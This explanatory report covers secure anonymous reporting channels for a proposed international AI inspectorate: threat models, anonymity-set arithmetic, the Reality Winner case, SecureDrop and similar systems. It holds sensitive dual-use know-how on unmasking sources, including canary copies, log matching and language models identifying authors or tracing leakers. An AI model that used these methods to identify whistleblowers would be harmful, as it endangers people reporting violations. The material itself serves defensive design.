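# Secure anonymous reporting channels for an international AI inspectorate

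## What an AI inspectorate's reporting channel is for, and whom it must withstand

An international AI inspectorate, created by agreement between states, would check whether governments and AI developers keep to the limits they have accepted on building and using advanced AI. Its inspectors might count specialised chips in data centres, examine the records of training runs (the long computations that produce a model) or interview engineers. The nearest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A reporting channel lets someone inside an AI lab (the source), usually an employee or a contractor, tell the inspectorate about a violation. The state whose compliance the report concerns (the inspected state) may badly want to know who the source is.

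No such inspectorate exists as of December 2026. The most concrete official step came in September, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The absence of the United States and China matters most because most frontier development happens there. At their own summit in September, those two countries agreed to a more limited step, a mechanism for their governments to communicate about AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November they also agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but Udinmwen (2026),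 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found no explanation from either side of how that would work.

The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their job as assessing evidence and building agreement; neither sends inspectors. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The EU's AI Office runs a tool for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act, but that is a single jurisdiction enforcing its own law. For a channel that crosses borders, the only sources are design papers.

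### Why the proposals rely on insiders

The fullest draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict research that makes AI more capable at a given scale. Inspectors can find and count large stocks of chips, but research is much harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centres are the only research inputs with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. Inspectors therefore have to rely on people who know about the research. The draft treaty lists whistleblowers among the means of locating chips and checking the research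 ban, and it has clauses on secrecy and on sharing information.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power draw. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The case for relying on people is that a large violation needs many participants, and large groups find it hard to keep a secret. The public credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, and such lists leave out the builders of data centres and the staff of suppliers. Insiders could also expose attempts to cheat the hardware layers, such as tampering with chips. A whistleblower programme could start soon,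 whereas much of the hardware still needs research.

Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A determined state could confine the work to a few well-vetted people and watch them closely. As AI systems do more of the engineering, fewer employees will have anything to report, though managers and data-centre staff would probably remain. One speculative remedy is to train these AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator would then need people to undo that training, and those people could report the violation.

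The requirements for a reporting channel depend on the adversary it must withstand. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey dozens of verification methods, expecting that the cheating parties would be well-resourced governments. They rate whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, and call for protection such as guaranteed asylum and for reporting channels "robust to intense state surveillance". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes extending asylum to the source's family.

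That standard rules out many familiar tools. Baker and colleagues consider TLS (the encryption that protects ordinary web pages), virtual private networks (which route traffic through an intermediary) and Tor (which passes it through several relays to hide who is talking to whom). These protect a message in transit, but they don't help someone whose laptop contains a hidden backdoor or who types under a camera. Tor may still be good enough for employees whom nobody watches closely. As an alternative, Baker and colleagues propose a building that the inspectorate secures itself. The inspected state must regularly send relevant employees there, all for visits of equal length, so that a visit reveals nothing about the visitor. Some companies in the supply chain have around 100,000 staff and cannot send everyone, so somebody must decide which employees are relevant, and the inspected state has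 an interest in that decision being wrong.

### What happened to thirty whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked to other industries for evidence of how much protection sources need in practice. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Washington-based Government Accountability Project and one on Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They filled in 58 fields for each case, mostly from interviews and press reports.

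At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers (57%) faced retaliation, and the sources are unclear about three more, who would bring the share to 67%. Harassment and unjust dismissal were the most common forms, and at least four people received death threats. Most of the insiders still worked for the organisation when they made their report, so the employer could observe them before, during and after it.

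Only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) sought anonymity when they reported. All four had it at first, but two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. The 13% is a poor measure of demand. Beri and Baker attribute it largely to their sampling, because lists of famous whistleblowers favour publicly identified people, and a source who stayed completely anonymous may never appear on one. They also suspect that acute stress led some people to decide badly. Others may have had reasons to go public, such as hoping that an employer would hesitate to punish them in full view. Eight of the 30 wanted protection or anonymity at some stage.

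A more important limitation for an inspectorate is that the sample includes only people who spoke up and had some success. It omits those who stayed silent because they had no safe channel, the people a new channel would have to win over. Even among those who spoke, at least 43% feared retaliation and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they said. Thirty cases, nearly three quarters of them American, are also weak evidence for what would happen to an engineer whose government treats a message to foreign inspectors as espionage. The 43% figure probably understates how common fear of retaliation would be among such engineers.

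### An invented lab

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, 150 of them on its main training team. Twelve people know that the lab hid a training run it was obliged to declare under the agreement. Three of them have opened the file that proves it. The lab's government has signed the agreement but wants the run to stay hidden. One of the twelve wants to tell the inspectorate.

A little arithmetic shows what a channel could change. Suppose that each person who knows would report with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the inspectorate hears from at least one of *n* such people is

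1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1%, twelve people give the inspectorate an 11% chance of hearing about the run. If all 150 members of the training team knew, the chance would be 78%, which is why a careful violator tells few people. The inspectorate cannot change how many people know, but it can try to raise *p*. Raising it to 5% would increase the chance with twelve people to 46%. These values of *p* are made up, and independence is a generous assumption, since colleagues share loyalties and fears. Still, small increases in each person's willingness to report can greatly increase the chance that the inspectorate hears about a run, and a violator who knows this has more reason not to cheat.

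### Anonymity, confidentiality and pseudonymity

People often use "anonymous" for any source whose name stays out of the papers. Three different arrangements hide behind the word.

Confidentiality means that the recipient knows who the source is, or could find out, and undertakes not to tell. Thomas Tamm, a US Justice Department lawyer who told *The New York Times* about secret wiretapping, had confidentiality. The reporters knew him and withheld his name. (Beri and Baker count him among their four anonymous cases, so on a strict definition the 13% is lower still.)

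Anonymity means that nobody, including the recipient, can tell who the source is. An unsigned letter with no return address is nearly anonymous if neither the paper nor the contents identify the writer.

A pseudonymous source keeps the same invented name, so the recipient can link one message to the next without knowing who wrote them. The person who gave German journalists the Panama Papers, a vast set of records on offshore companies, corresponded with them as "John Doe".

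If the employee at the invented lab reports confidentially, the inspectorate can confirm that the employee works there and ask which data centre the run used. But the employee's name is then in a file or in somebody's memory, and a thief, a briber or a court may get it. With full anonymity there is no name to get, but the inspectorate receives a single message and cannot ask about it. A pseudonym lets the inspectorate ask questions, but every answer adds to a single profile of the employee.

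### Encryption, signatures, hashes and metadata

Most technical proposals for such a channel combine a few standard tools.

In public-key encryption, the inspectorate generates two mathematically linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anybody can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it, so the employee and the inspectorate never need to meet to agree on a secret. The weak spot is the way the public key is published. If the inspected state can substitute its own key on the web page where the employee looks for the inspectorate's, the employee will encrypt a report that the state can read.

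A key pair also lets its owner sign messages. The owner uses the private key to compute a digital signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with that private key for exactly that message. The inspectorate could sign its instructions so that sources can recognise forgeries. A source could sign messages too, but using a key that the lab had issued to a named employee would reveal the source's name as well as prove where they work.

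A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the source sends the hash of the incriminating file, inspectors who later find that file on the lab's servers can confirm that it is unaltered. Hashes hide guessable information poorly, though. An investigator who finds the hash of a name can hash all 5,000 names on the staff list in a fraction of a second and look for the match.

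Encryption hides the content of a report but leaves much of its metadata visible. Metadata is the record of who communicated, when, from where and how much. If the employee connects directly to the inspectorate's server from home at 11:10 p.m. and uploads 40 megabytes, the internet provider cannot read the report, but it can log the connection, the time and the volume. Those records may be enough for an investigator with twelve suspects to identify the employee.

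### The adversaries

Five parties might try to read a report or identify its source. The table lists them from least to most access to the report once the inspectorate has it. Ranking them by their power to punish the source would give a different order, because the inspected state has much more of that power than the others.

| Adversary | What it can see | What it can compel or do |
|---|---|---|
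| Employer | Work devices and accounts, records of who opened which file, door badges, cameras on its premises | Question staff, inspect work devices, dismiss, sue |
| Inspected state | Whatever the employer holds; phone, internet, bank and travel records; the contents of devices it has hacked | Search, arrest, order companies to hand over data, press relatives |
| Other states | Traffic that crosses their networks; whatever their intelligence services steal | Give orders to companies and citizens under their own law, including citizens on the inspectorate's staff |
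| Host state | Visitors to the inspectorate's offices, and the traffic in and out of them | Give orders to local telecom firms, landlords and suppliers; enter the premises by force |
| Inspectorate's own staff | The decrypted report and, under confidentiality, the name | Copy, leak or sell what they read |

Of the adversaries the channel must withstand, the employer knows the most about its own staff but has the narrowest reach. In the invented lab, its logs already show which three people opened the file, but it normally cannot see what an employee does at home on a private phone.

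The inspected state does not face that limit, because it can compel others to help it. Since 2017, Chinese law has required organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. In the United States, the FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer records from telecom companies without a judge's approval, and can usually forbid the company to disclose the demand. A government that takes part in the violation can also match the lab's file logs against a phone company's connection records.

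Other states have less interest in punishing the source. They may want the lab's technical secrets, which a detailed report could contain, or early warning of what a rival is doing. Their intelligence services can also trade the source's name to one another. A government that wants inspectors inside a competitor's lab could submit a convincing false report. The channel therefore has to resist forgery as well as spying, but these goals conflict because the easiest way to test a report is to find out who sent it.

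The host state controls the territory where the inspectorate has its offices or servers. Treaties can make an organisation's premises and files legally inviolable, but this does not stop the host from listening in secretly. The host may also be the inspected state itself, since the secure buildings that Baker and colleagues propose would stand near the labs, on that state's territory.

Encryption does not protect a source from the staff authorised to read reports, because someone has to decrypt a report to act on it. Governments can put pressure on those staff through the careers they will return to at home and by threatening their families. Pressure may also come from the body that oversees them. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the first members of the Executive Council that governs the whole agreement, so an engineer in either country would be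 reporting to a body that their own government helps to run.

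## How few people could have written the report

An investigator who can neither read a report nor trace its delivery can still ask who could have written it. A report's anonymity set is everyone who could have sent it, given what the investigator knows. Security researchers who designed a whistleblowing tool for newspaper apps warn in Light Blue Touchpaper's *CoverDrop* that this set is often quite small.

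### Measuring an anonymity set

Counting heads is not enough, because an investigator rarely suspects everyone equally. If the investigator gives each person *i* a probability *pᵢ* of being the source, the entropy of those suspicions, in bits, is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

and the effective size of the anonymity set is 2 to the power of *H*. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so *H* is roughly the number of such questions the investigator still has to settle.

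Twelve people at the invented lab know about the hidden training run. If their government suspects all twelve equally, the entropy is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, and the effective size is 12. If it thinks one of them is 70% likely to be the source and splits the remaining 30% evenly among the other eleven, the entropy falls to 1.9 bits and the effective size to 3.8. Even 3.8 overstates the source's protection, because an investigator who arrested the main suspect would be right seven times out of ten. A source should therefore worry about the largest single probability as well as the effective size.

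Weak clues add up quickly. Suppose one of the twelve once complained to a manager about the run and flew abroad last month. If the investigator thinks each fact makes a person five times as likely to be the source, and treats the two facts as independent, that person gets a weight of 25, against 1 for each of the eleven colleagues. The probability that this person is the source is then 25/36, or 69%.

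### From 5,000 people to three

The table shows the steps of the investigator's search in the invented lab. Its last row again assumes that a complaint makes a person five times as likely to be the source.

| What the investigator knows | People who fit | Entropy (bits) | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source works at the lab | 5,000 | 12.3 | 5,000 |
| The report describes the main training team's work | 150 | 7.2 | 150 |
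| The report mentions the hidden run | 12 | 3.6 | 12 |
| The report has details found only in the incriminating file | 3 | 1.6 | 3 |
| One of those three had complained to a manager | 3 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Most of the loss of anonymity comes from what the report says, even if the government never sees it. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, point out that an organisation can watch whom the inspectors visit and when. If only a few employees had the relevant information, the visit suggests who reported. Random inspections can provide some cover, but they warn that their mathematical guarantee does not extend to leaked access logs, very narrow inspections or retaliation based on other information.

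A lab can use access logs to list who could have known a particular fact, and software can now do the matching. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal leakers*, OpenAI's security team gives a news story about internal matters to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack and e-mail. The model finds files or channels containing the same information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. A lab could run the same search on inspectors' questions.

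Timing narrows the list further. At least 67% of the whistleblowers studied by Beri and Baker made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, so it would make sense for an investigator to start with people who learned of the run recently. Border and phone records would show who had travelled to a city where the inspectorate has an office.

Earlier internal complaints may be the hardest clue to a whistleblower's identity to avoid. Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside their own organisation, and at least 83% eventually went to an outsider, so many had already identified themselves as unhappy before they approached an external body. An encrypted channel cannot remove a complaint from a manager's inbox or memory. If the inspectorate wants anonymous sources, it has to reach them before they complain internally, which conflicts with the usual advice to raise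 a concern there first.

### The Reality Winner case

In May 2017, Reality Winner, a contractor at a US intelligence agency's site in Georgia, printed a top-secret report and mailed it to the news outlet *The Intercept*. *Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017), written by the FBI agent who sought her arrest, describes how investigators found her.

On 30 May the outlet contacted the agency about a forthcoming story and gave it a copy of the report. The pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out by hand. The agency checked its logs and found that six people had printed the report. It then examined their desk computers, and only Winner's showed e-mail contact with the outlet. The agency notified the FBI on 1 June. Garrick spoke to Winner at her home on 3 June, and she admitted printing, removing and posting the report.

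Singling out one of six equally likely suspects takes about 2.6 bits of information, and one further fact was enough to send an agent to Winner's home. Other facts also pointed to her. emptywheel's *Maddow's Forgery and Mistaken Timing* quotes a search-warrant affidavit according to which Winner had searched the classified system for terms that led her to the report, and had printed no other intelligence report that month.

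A channel that hid all contact with the outlet would have removed the e-mails, the most damaging clue, but not the six names, her searches or her unusual print job. The recipient could have helped more by not showing the agency a copy. Without the creases, investigators would have had less reason to start with the people who had printed the report, and might have had to consider everyone who had opened it on a screen.

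### Marks in documents

The agency's own logs recorded who had printed what, so it did not need the printer dots that popular accounts often blame for Winner's arrest. Many colour laser printers add a faint grid of yellow dots to each page, which encodes the printer's serial number and often the date and time. People who examined the copy that *The Intercept* published did find such dots, but Garrick's affidavit never mentions them.

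A printer's tracking dots matter more when the printer keeps no log or the investigator has only a photograph of a page. Digital files have equivalents, such as an author's name in the file's properties or an invisible watermark.

A lab can also plant marks by giving each reader a slightly different copy. The difference might be a synonym, a rounded number, or one space instead of two after a full stop. Each place with two possible versions carries one bit, so four such places can give twelve readers distinct copies, and thirteen can do so for 5,000. A source who forwards the file, or quotes a sentence containing the marks, reveals which copy they were given.

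This trap also catches a source who sends only the file's hash, because each altered copy has a different one. A lab that saw the hash could compare it with the hash of every copy and find the match, so the inspectorate should never show the lab a hash it received from a source. The hash may also fail to match the copy that inspectors find on the server.

Retyping the important facts in new words removes most identifying marks, though a planted false number would remain. The inspectorate also receives only an assertion instead of a document it might have had.

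### Writing style

A report retains its author's writing habits even when retyped. In 2012 Narayanan and colleagues used statistics of writing style to identify the right author among 100,000 in 20% of cases, according to *Protecting Anonymous Speech* (2021). *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) notes that work on anonymity nevertheless focused more on securing the channel than on the text.

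Language models have since made that neglect much more dangerous. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models to name the author of a single text without giving them web access, a list of candidates or writing samples. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, identified who wrote 55% of 15,136 confidential reviews from ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. On more recent public texts, the model was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence.

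This result is unusually relevant because frontier labs hire the kind of people who review for ICML. But the risk of being identified varies greatly from person to person. Desai and colleagues asked the model to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. A well-published scientist at the invented lab would be in real danger, while a data-centre technician who has written little online would be nearly safe from this method.

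The inspected state has better methods, because it can seize writing samples. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, that shortlisted 20 possible authors of a news article. The list included the true author in 1.2% of cases when the agent had to search the web, and in 78.1% when it had a database of authors' earlier articles. Confirming that a particular suspect wrote a text was harder. With ten samples of the suspect's writing and no database, the agent scored 0.65 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and simpler methods scored about 0.5. Newer models would probably do better. An investigator at the invented lab already has a shortlist of twelve people and years of their e-mail.

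The evidence that language models can tell close colleagues apart is fairly weak. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested whether a model could pick a paper's author from five researchers in the same field, given only the title and abstract. The model ranked the true author first in 42% of cases, compared with 11% for twenty graduate researchers and 20% for guessing. When the model listed just enough candidates to account for half of its total confidence, the list averaged about two names and included the true author in 61.6% of cases. With more closely matched candidates, the list averaged 2.8 names and included the true author only 51% of the time, no better than drawing that many names at random. Twelve people who work on the same training run may be just as hard to separate by subject matter. But even a weak signal can be enough to identify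 the writer when an investigator also knows about a complaint or a trip.

A source who keeps writing reveals personal details as well as a writing style. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that built profiles from people's posts on the forum Hacker News and searched the web for their real names. After the researchers removed direct identifiers, the agent correctly identified 226 of 338 people and named the wrong person in 25 cases, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. These people had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they were probably easier to identify than someone who was hiding. But the agent had to search the whole web, whereas an investigator with a staff list can compare details such as a commute or a former employer with a few personnel files.

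Rewriting a text with a model can make its author harder to identify. When Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of another set of private reviews, the share that two frontier models could attribute fell from about 41% to about 15%. Rewriting helped much less with authors whom a model knew very well. Of 34 stories by such writers, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Models correctly attributed only 1–4% of published reviews that a detector classed as AI-generated to their human authors. A source would therefore do better to give a model the bare facts and let it write the report than to ask it to polish a draft. The model should run on a device that the state does not control, since using a commercial chatbot would leave the facts with a company that the state may be able to compel to disclose them. The inspectorate could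 achieve a similar effect with a form that has fields for dates, places and quantities and little room for prose.

### How many people build frontier AI

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies together employ about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors listed for six models, including 470 for GPT-5 and 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and reached 2,708. They raised the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which publish too little for their contributors to be counted. They think the group critical to frontier development is much smaller, probably in the hundreds. They cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust "sub-150" people with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model.

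These numbers are rough, because the contributor lists use different rules for who counts and Luan was judging individual talent rather than team size. The invented lab also overstates the source's anonymity, since it has as many staff as Scher and colleagues estimate for the technical workforce of all the leading companies combined. For comparison, the median organisation in Beri and Baker's sample had 38,425 employees.

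If 150 people know a secret, about seven yes-or-no facts are enough to identify the one who reported it, provided each fact rules out half the remaining suspects. Seniority, office, native language and a recent holiday could provide several of these facts. Scher and colleagues suggest that top researchers are few enough for parties to an agreement to track what a significant fraction of them are doing. An inspected state can track its own researchers at least as easily, and can start long before anyone sends a report.

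### Is anonymity worthless in a tiny team?

The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. A report specific enough to guide inspectors contains facts that few people know.
2. The inspected state will learn roughly which facts reached the inspectorate, if only from where the inspectors go and what they request.
3. The state can list the people who knew those facts.
4. The state can punish people on a short list without establishing which of them was the source.

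If all four premises are true, withholding the source's name protects nobody, and employees who understand this will stay silent. The third premise is the least certain, because logs record who opened a file but not who overheard a conversation or glimpsed a screen. More people may therefore have had the information than the official list shows, but those on the list would still have reason to worry.

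A common answer to the fourth premise is that suspicion is not proof, but how much this helps depends on how much certainty the state requires. If it punishes anyone whose probability of being the source exceeds *t*, and suspicion is even, everyone is safe only when the set of suspects has at least 1/*t* members. Two equal suspects are enough to protect the source from a court that requires 95% certainty, but protection from a security service that acts on anything above 5% takes a set of 20. The twelve people at the invented lab each have an 8.3% probability of being the source, so they would be safe from the court but not from the security service.

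If the government punished all twelve people to reach one, it would lose eleven loyal specialists in the middle of a secret project and might give some of them a reason to talk. But it has less drastic options, such as cancelling passports, moving people to other work or watching all twelve until one makes a mistake. Uncertainty about which of them wrote the report might keep the source out of prison for a while, but it would not stop a state that needs no proof from watching the source.

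Delay and paraphrase work better because they enlarge the set of people who could have written the report. If the source waits until 40 people know about the run, suspicion spread evenly falls to 2.5% each, and the link between opening the file and sending the report weakens. The inspectorate can add to the delay by holding a report until another one matches it. But the hidden run may finish first, and a careful violator may never tell a thirteenth person. Paraphrase has smaller drawbacks and removes most marks and much of the style, but it leaves the facts as revealing as before.

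The best reply is that the first premise is wrong, because a report can direct inspectors to evidence that many people could have seen. Suppose the source doesn't mention the file but points to a data centre whose power use that month was far above what the lab had declared. Perhaps 400 employees and contractors could have noticed. The government may still be more suspicious of the twelve who knew what the power was for. If it considers each of them ten times as likely as any of the others to be the source, the probability for each is about 2%, below even the security service's threshold.

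This reply still works against a state that needs no proof, provided that the power records alone are enough to justify an inspection and the inspectors never reveal that they knew more. It is hardest for the three people who opened the file, because they have the strongest evidence and would have to leave it out of their report to stay hidden.

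## Systems for submitting reports and documents

A source has to deliver a report and may have to answer questions about it later. The obvious starting point is SecureDrop, open-source software that the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US nonprofit, maintains for news organisations. *The New Yorker* launched the first version in May 2013. An inspectorate could run the same software with its own staff in place of the journalists.

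### From the source's screen to the reader's and back

Suppose an employee at an AI lab wants to report a data centre's unexplained power use. The employee opens Tor Browser on a personal laptop, preferably away from home, and goes to the inspectorate's SecureDrop page, which can be reached only through the Tor network. The server therefore never receives the laptop's IP address.

SecureDrop's *How To Submit* tells sources to set the browser to its "Safest" level, which turns off JavaScript, the code that web pages run on a visitor's machine. The page then displays a codename made of random words, which serves as both username and password. The employee must memorise it, or write it down and later destroy the note. Myers (2025), one of the system's engineers, says in the talk *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* that the codename has seven words from a list of about 7,000. That makes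 7,000⁷ possible codenames, or about 89 bits, which is far too many to guess. The employee types a message and uploads a file of up to 500 MB, which is ample for power records but too small for a frontier model's weights. The employee then restarts the browser to clear the session.

The server encrypts the submission with the inspectorate's public key and writes only the encrypted version to disk. It also keeps the date and time of each source's latest message, and deletes the previous date when a new message arrives.

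A reader at the inspectorate downloads the encrypted file over Tor. In the original design, the reader then carries it on a USB stick to the secure viewing station, a laptop that holds the private key and never connects to the internet. Malware hidden in the file might infect that laptop but could not send anything out. Freedom of the Press Foundation has been replacing this routine with SecureDrop Workstation, a single laptop that opens files inside virtual machines (simulated computers) isolated from one another. The Workstation left its pilot stage in 2024, according to the foundation's *SecureDrop looking back at 2025* (2025).

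The reader types a question asking which month the power records cover. The server holds the question until the employee logs in again with the codename, reads it and deletes it. The inspectorate cannot alert the employee to the question, because it has no address for them.

The server is the weak spot because it receives the report in readable form before encrypting it. SecureDrop therefore lacks end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. Anyone who controls the running server can read codenames, submissions and replies as they pass through, according to SecureDrop's *Threat Model*. Police who seize the server while it is switched on may also find readable submissions from the past 24 hours in its memory.

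The foundation relies mainly on legal protection against seizure. SecureDrop's documentation requires a news organisation to own the servers and keep them on its premises, so that the authorities must serve any legal order on the organisation, which can fight it in court. A hosting company might hand over the data without telling anyone. An inspectorate gains less from this arrangement because its host state may want the files.

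### Why replies are the hard part

A source can easily write to the inspectorate, which can publish its address and encryption key. Replying is harder because the inspectorate doesn't know who or where the source is. Myers describes a partial solution in which the source includes a key for replies in the first message. The source then needs the matching private key at the next visit, but storing it on a laptop would leave evidence for anyone who searched the laptop.

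The Freedom of the Press Foundation built a prototype of SecureDrop on the protocol behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app, but the protocol won't work for sources who keep only a seven-word passphrase. Signal changes its keys as a conversation goes on, so each participant's phone has to store and update a good deal of data, and these sources have nowhere to store it.

The server could store the data for the source in encrypted form. One more encrypted file would not stand out on a service with millions of users, but a SecureDrop server might have one or two users a day, so anyone inspecting the server could tell from a new file that a new source had arrived.

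Another option is to let everyone download every waiting message and try to decrypt each one. The server would then need no record of which message belongs to whom. But any visitor could count the messages, and an intelligence agency could copy them all daily and wait for a quantum computer able to break the encryption.

### The SecureDrop Protocol

The foundation's answer is a new protocol, which it developed with researchers at ETH Zurich. Berra, Linker and colleagues (2026), in *The SecureDrop Protocol*, present the design and analyse its security. In outline, a report and its reply would travel as follows:

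1. The source receives a passphrase and keeps nothing else. At every visit, the browser has to work out the source's keys afresh from the passphrase.
2. The browser encrypts the report before it leaves the laptop, so the server stores something that only the inspectorate's readers can decrypt. The report includes the key they need for a reply.
3. The server creates no account, and therefore has no list of sources to lose.
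4. A reader encrypts a reply and leaves it on the server.
5. When the source returns, the browser asks for a fixed number of "clues", 500 in Myers's example. If a reply is waiting, one clue decrypts with the source's key and gives the information needed to download that message. If not, all 500 are unreadable.

The server gives every visitor the same number of clues, so an outsider cannot tell how many messages it holds. It also makes new clues for each request, which prevents anyone from comparing sets from different days to see whether a message has arrived.

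A little algebra shows how a server can make a clue for somebody it cannot identify. Let the source have a secret number *f* and a matching public key *F* = *g*ᶠ, in a mathematical system where nobody can feasibly work out *f* from *F*. The reader who writes the reply picks a random number *x* and attaches two values to the message, *X* = *g*ˣ and *Z* = *F*ˣ. For each request, the server picks a new random number *r*, sends out *X*ʳ, and encrypts the message's location with a key computed from *Z*ʳ. The source can compute that key as well, because

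(*X*ʳ)ᶠ = *g*ᶠˣʳ = *Z*ʳ.

Other visitors cannot compute it because they lack *f*. The server can produce the clue without *F*, and therefore without learning whose key will open it.

The protocol also makes individual messages deniable, which means that the recipient can check that a message is authentic but cannot prove it to others, usually because the recipient could have forged it. If the source signed a report instead, anyone who stole the inspectorate's files could use the signature to prove which key had produced it. Deniability might help the source in court, though not against a security service that acts on suspicion. The inspectorate loses little, since it should rely on what its inspectors find rather than on the report.

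The encryption is "hybrid post-quantum", meaning it combines a conventional method with one designed to resist quantum computers, so an attacker would have to break both. Long-term protection matters more to an inspectorate than to most newsrooms, because an engineer who reports at 30 may live within the same state's reach for another fifty years.

Berra and colleagues checked the design with two kinds of proof. For the first, they used Tamarin, a program that treats encryption as unbreakable and searches for any sequence of steps that would let an attacker defeat the protocol. The second kind, called "game-based", deals with the encryption itself. Each proof defines a contest, such as telling which of two messages a ciphertext contains, and shows that anyone who could reliably win it could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Both kinds cover only the design, so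 they don't rule out programming errors.

In their benchmarks, the protocol ran at a practical speed in a browser, even though the browser has to try hundreds of clues at each visit. Deployment has barely begun. At the end of 2025 the foundation still described the protocol as "further out on the horizon", and in July 2026 Berra and colleagues described deployment as a plan, with integration work starting that year.

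### Hotlines, vendors' forms, GlobaLeaks and Hush Line

Many organisations take reports by telephone or through a web form that an outside company runs. Two open-source alternatives are GlobaLeaks, which an organisation can install on its own server, and Hush Line, which hosts tip lines for others. The table compares these options with SecureDrop. "Operator" means whoever runs the phone line or server, which may not be the inspectorate.

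| System | Can the operator read reports? | Can the operator identify the source? | What does a seized server reveal? | Can readers reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone hotline | Yes | Often, from the number or the voice | Any recordings, notes and call records | Only if the caller leaves a number or rings again |
| Vendor's web form | Usually | Often, from the internet address | Whatever the vendor stores, which may include addresses and times | Usually, through a case number and password |
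| GlobaLeaks | Not from stored data alone, but possibly by tampering with the running server | Possibly from the internet address, unless the source uses Tor | Encrypted reports | Yes, through a 16-digit receipt |
| Hush Line | No, if the web page it sends is genuine | Possibly from the internet address, unless the source uses Tor | Encrypted messages | Yes, through encrypted chat |
| SecureDrop today | Yes, as they arrive | Not from the connection | Encrypted files, plus recent readable ones if the server is running | Yes, through the codename |
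| SecureDrop Protocol | No, if the web page it sends is genuine | Not from the connection | Encrypted messages and no accounts | Yes, through the passphrase |

Hotlines offer the least protection against a state because, as Myers notes, the authorities can ask a phone company for its calling and texting logs. In the hypothetical lab, the government would only need to check whether any of twelve numbers had called the inspectorate. A hotline may still suit someone in a country that is not party to the violation, or someone who cannot use a computer safely, but the inspectorate should warn callers about the logs before they say anything.

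A vendor can still be able to read every report submitted through its form, even when the connection is encrypted. A state can also compel the vendor to disclose them, perhaps in secret. These risks may be acceptable for complaints about expenses, but an inspectorate whose adversaries are governments should not use a vendor's form.

GlobaLeaks makes a more serious attempt to protect the source. According to GlobaLeaks' *Application security*, the server gives each source a random 16-digit receipt, which is easier to hide because it looks like a phone number. The receipt has about 53 bits of entropy, fewer than SecureDrop's codename, but checking each guess takes a lot of time and computation. The software encrypts reports and is designed to avoid logging anything that could identify a source. Its main weakness is that the server creates the receipt and decrypts users' keys when they make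 requests, so an attacker who had altered the running server could probably copy both. GlobaLeaks also accepts ordinary browsers, which is convenient but lets the server see the visitor's internet address and the internet provider see which site the visitor opened.

An inspectorate using GlobaLeaks would need to change one default setting. To stop attackers from overloading the system, GlobaLeaks blocks further reports once an organisation has received ten in an hour. A state could keep real sources out by sending ten junk reports every hour.

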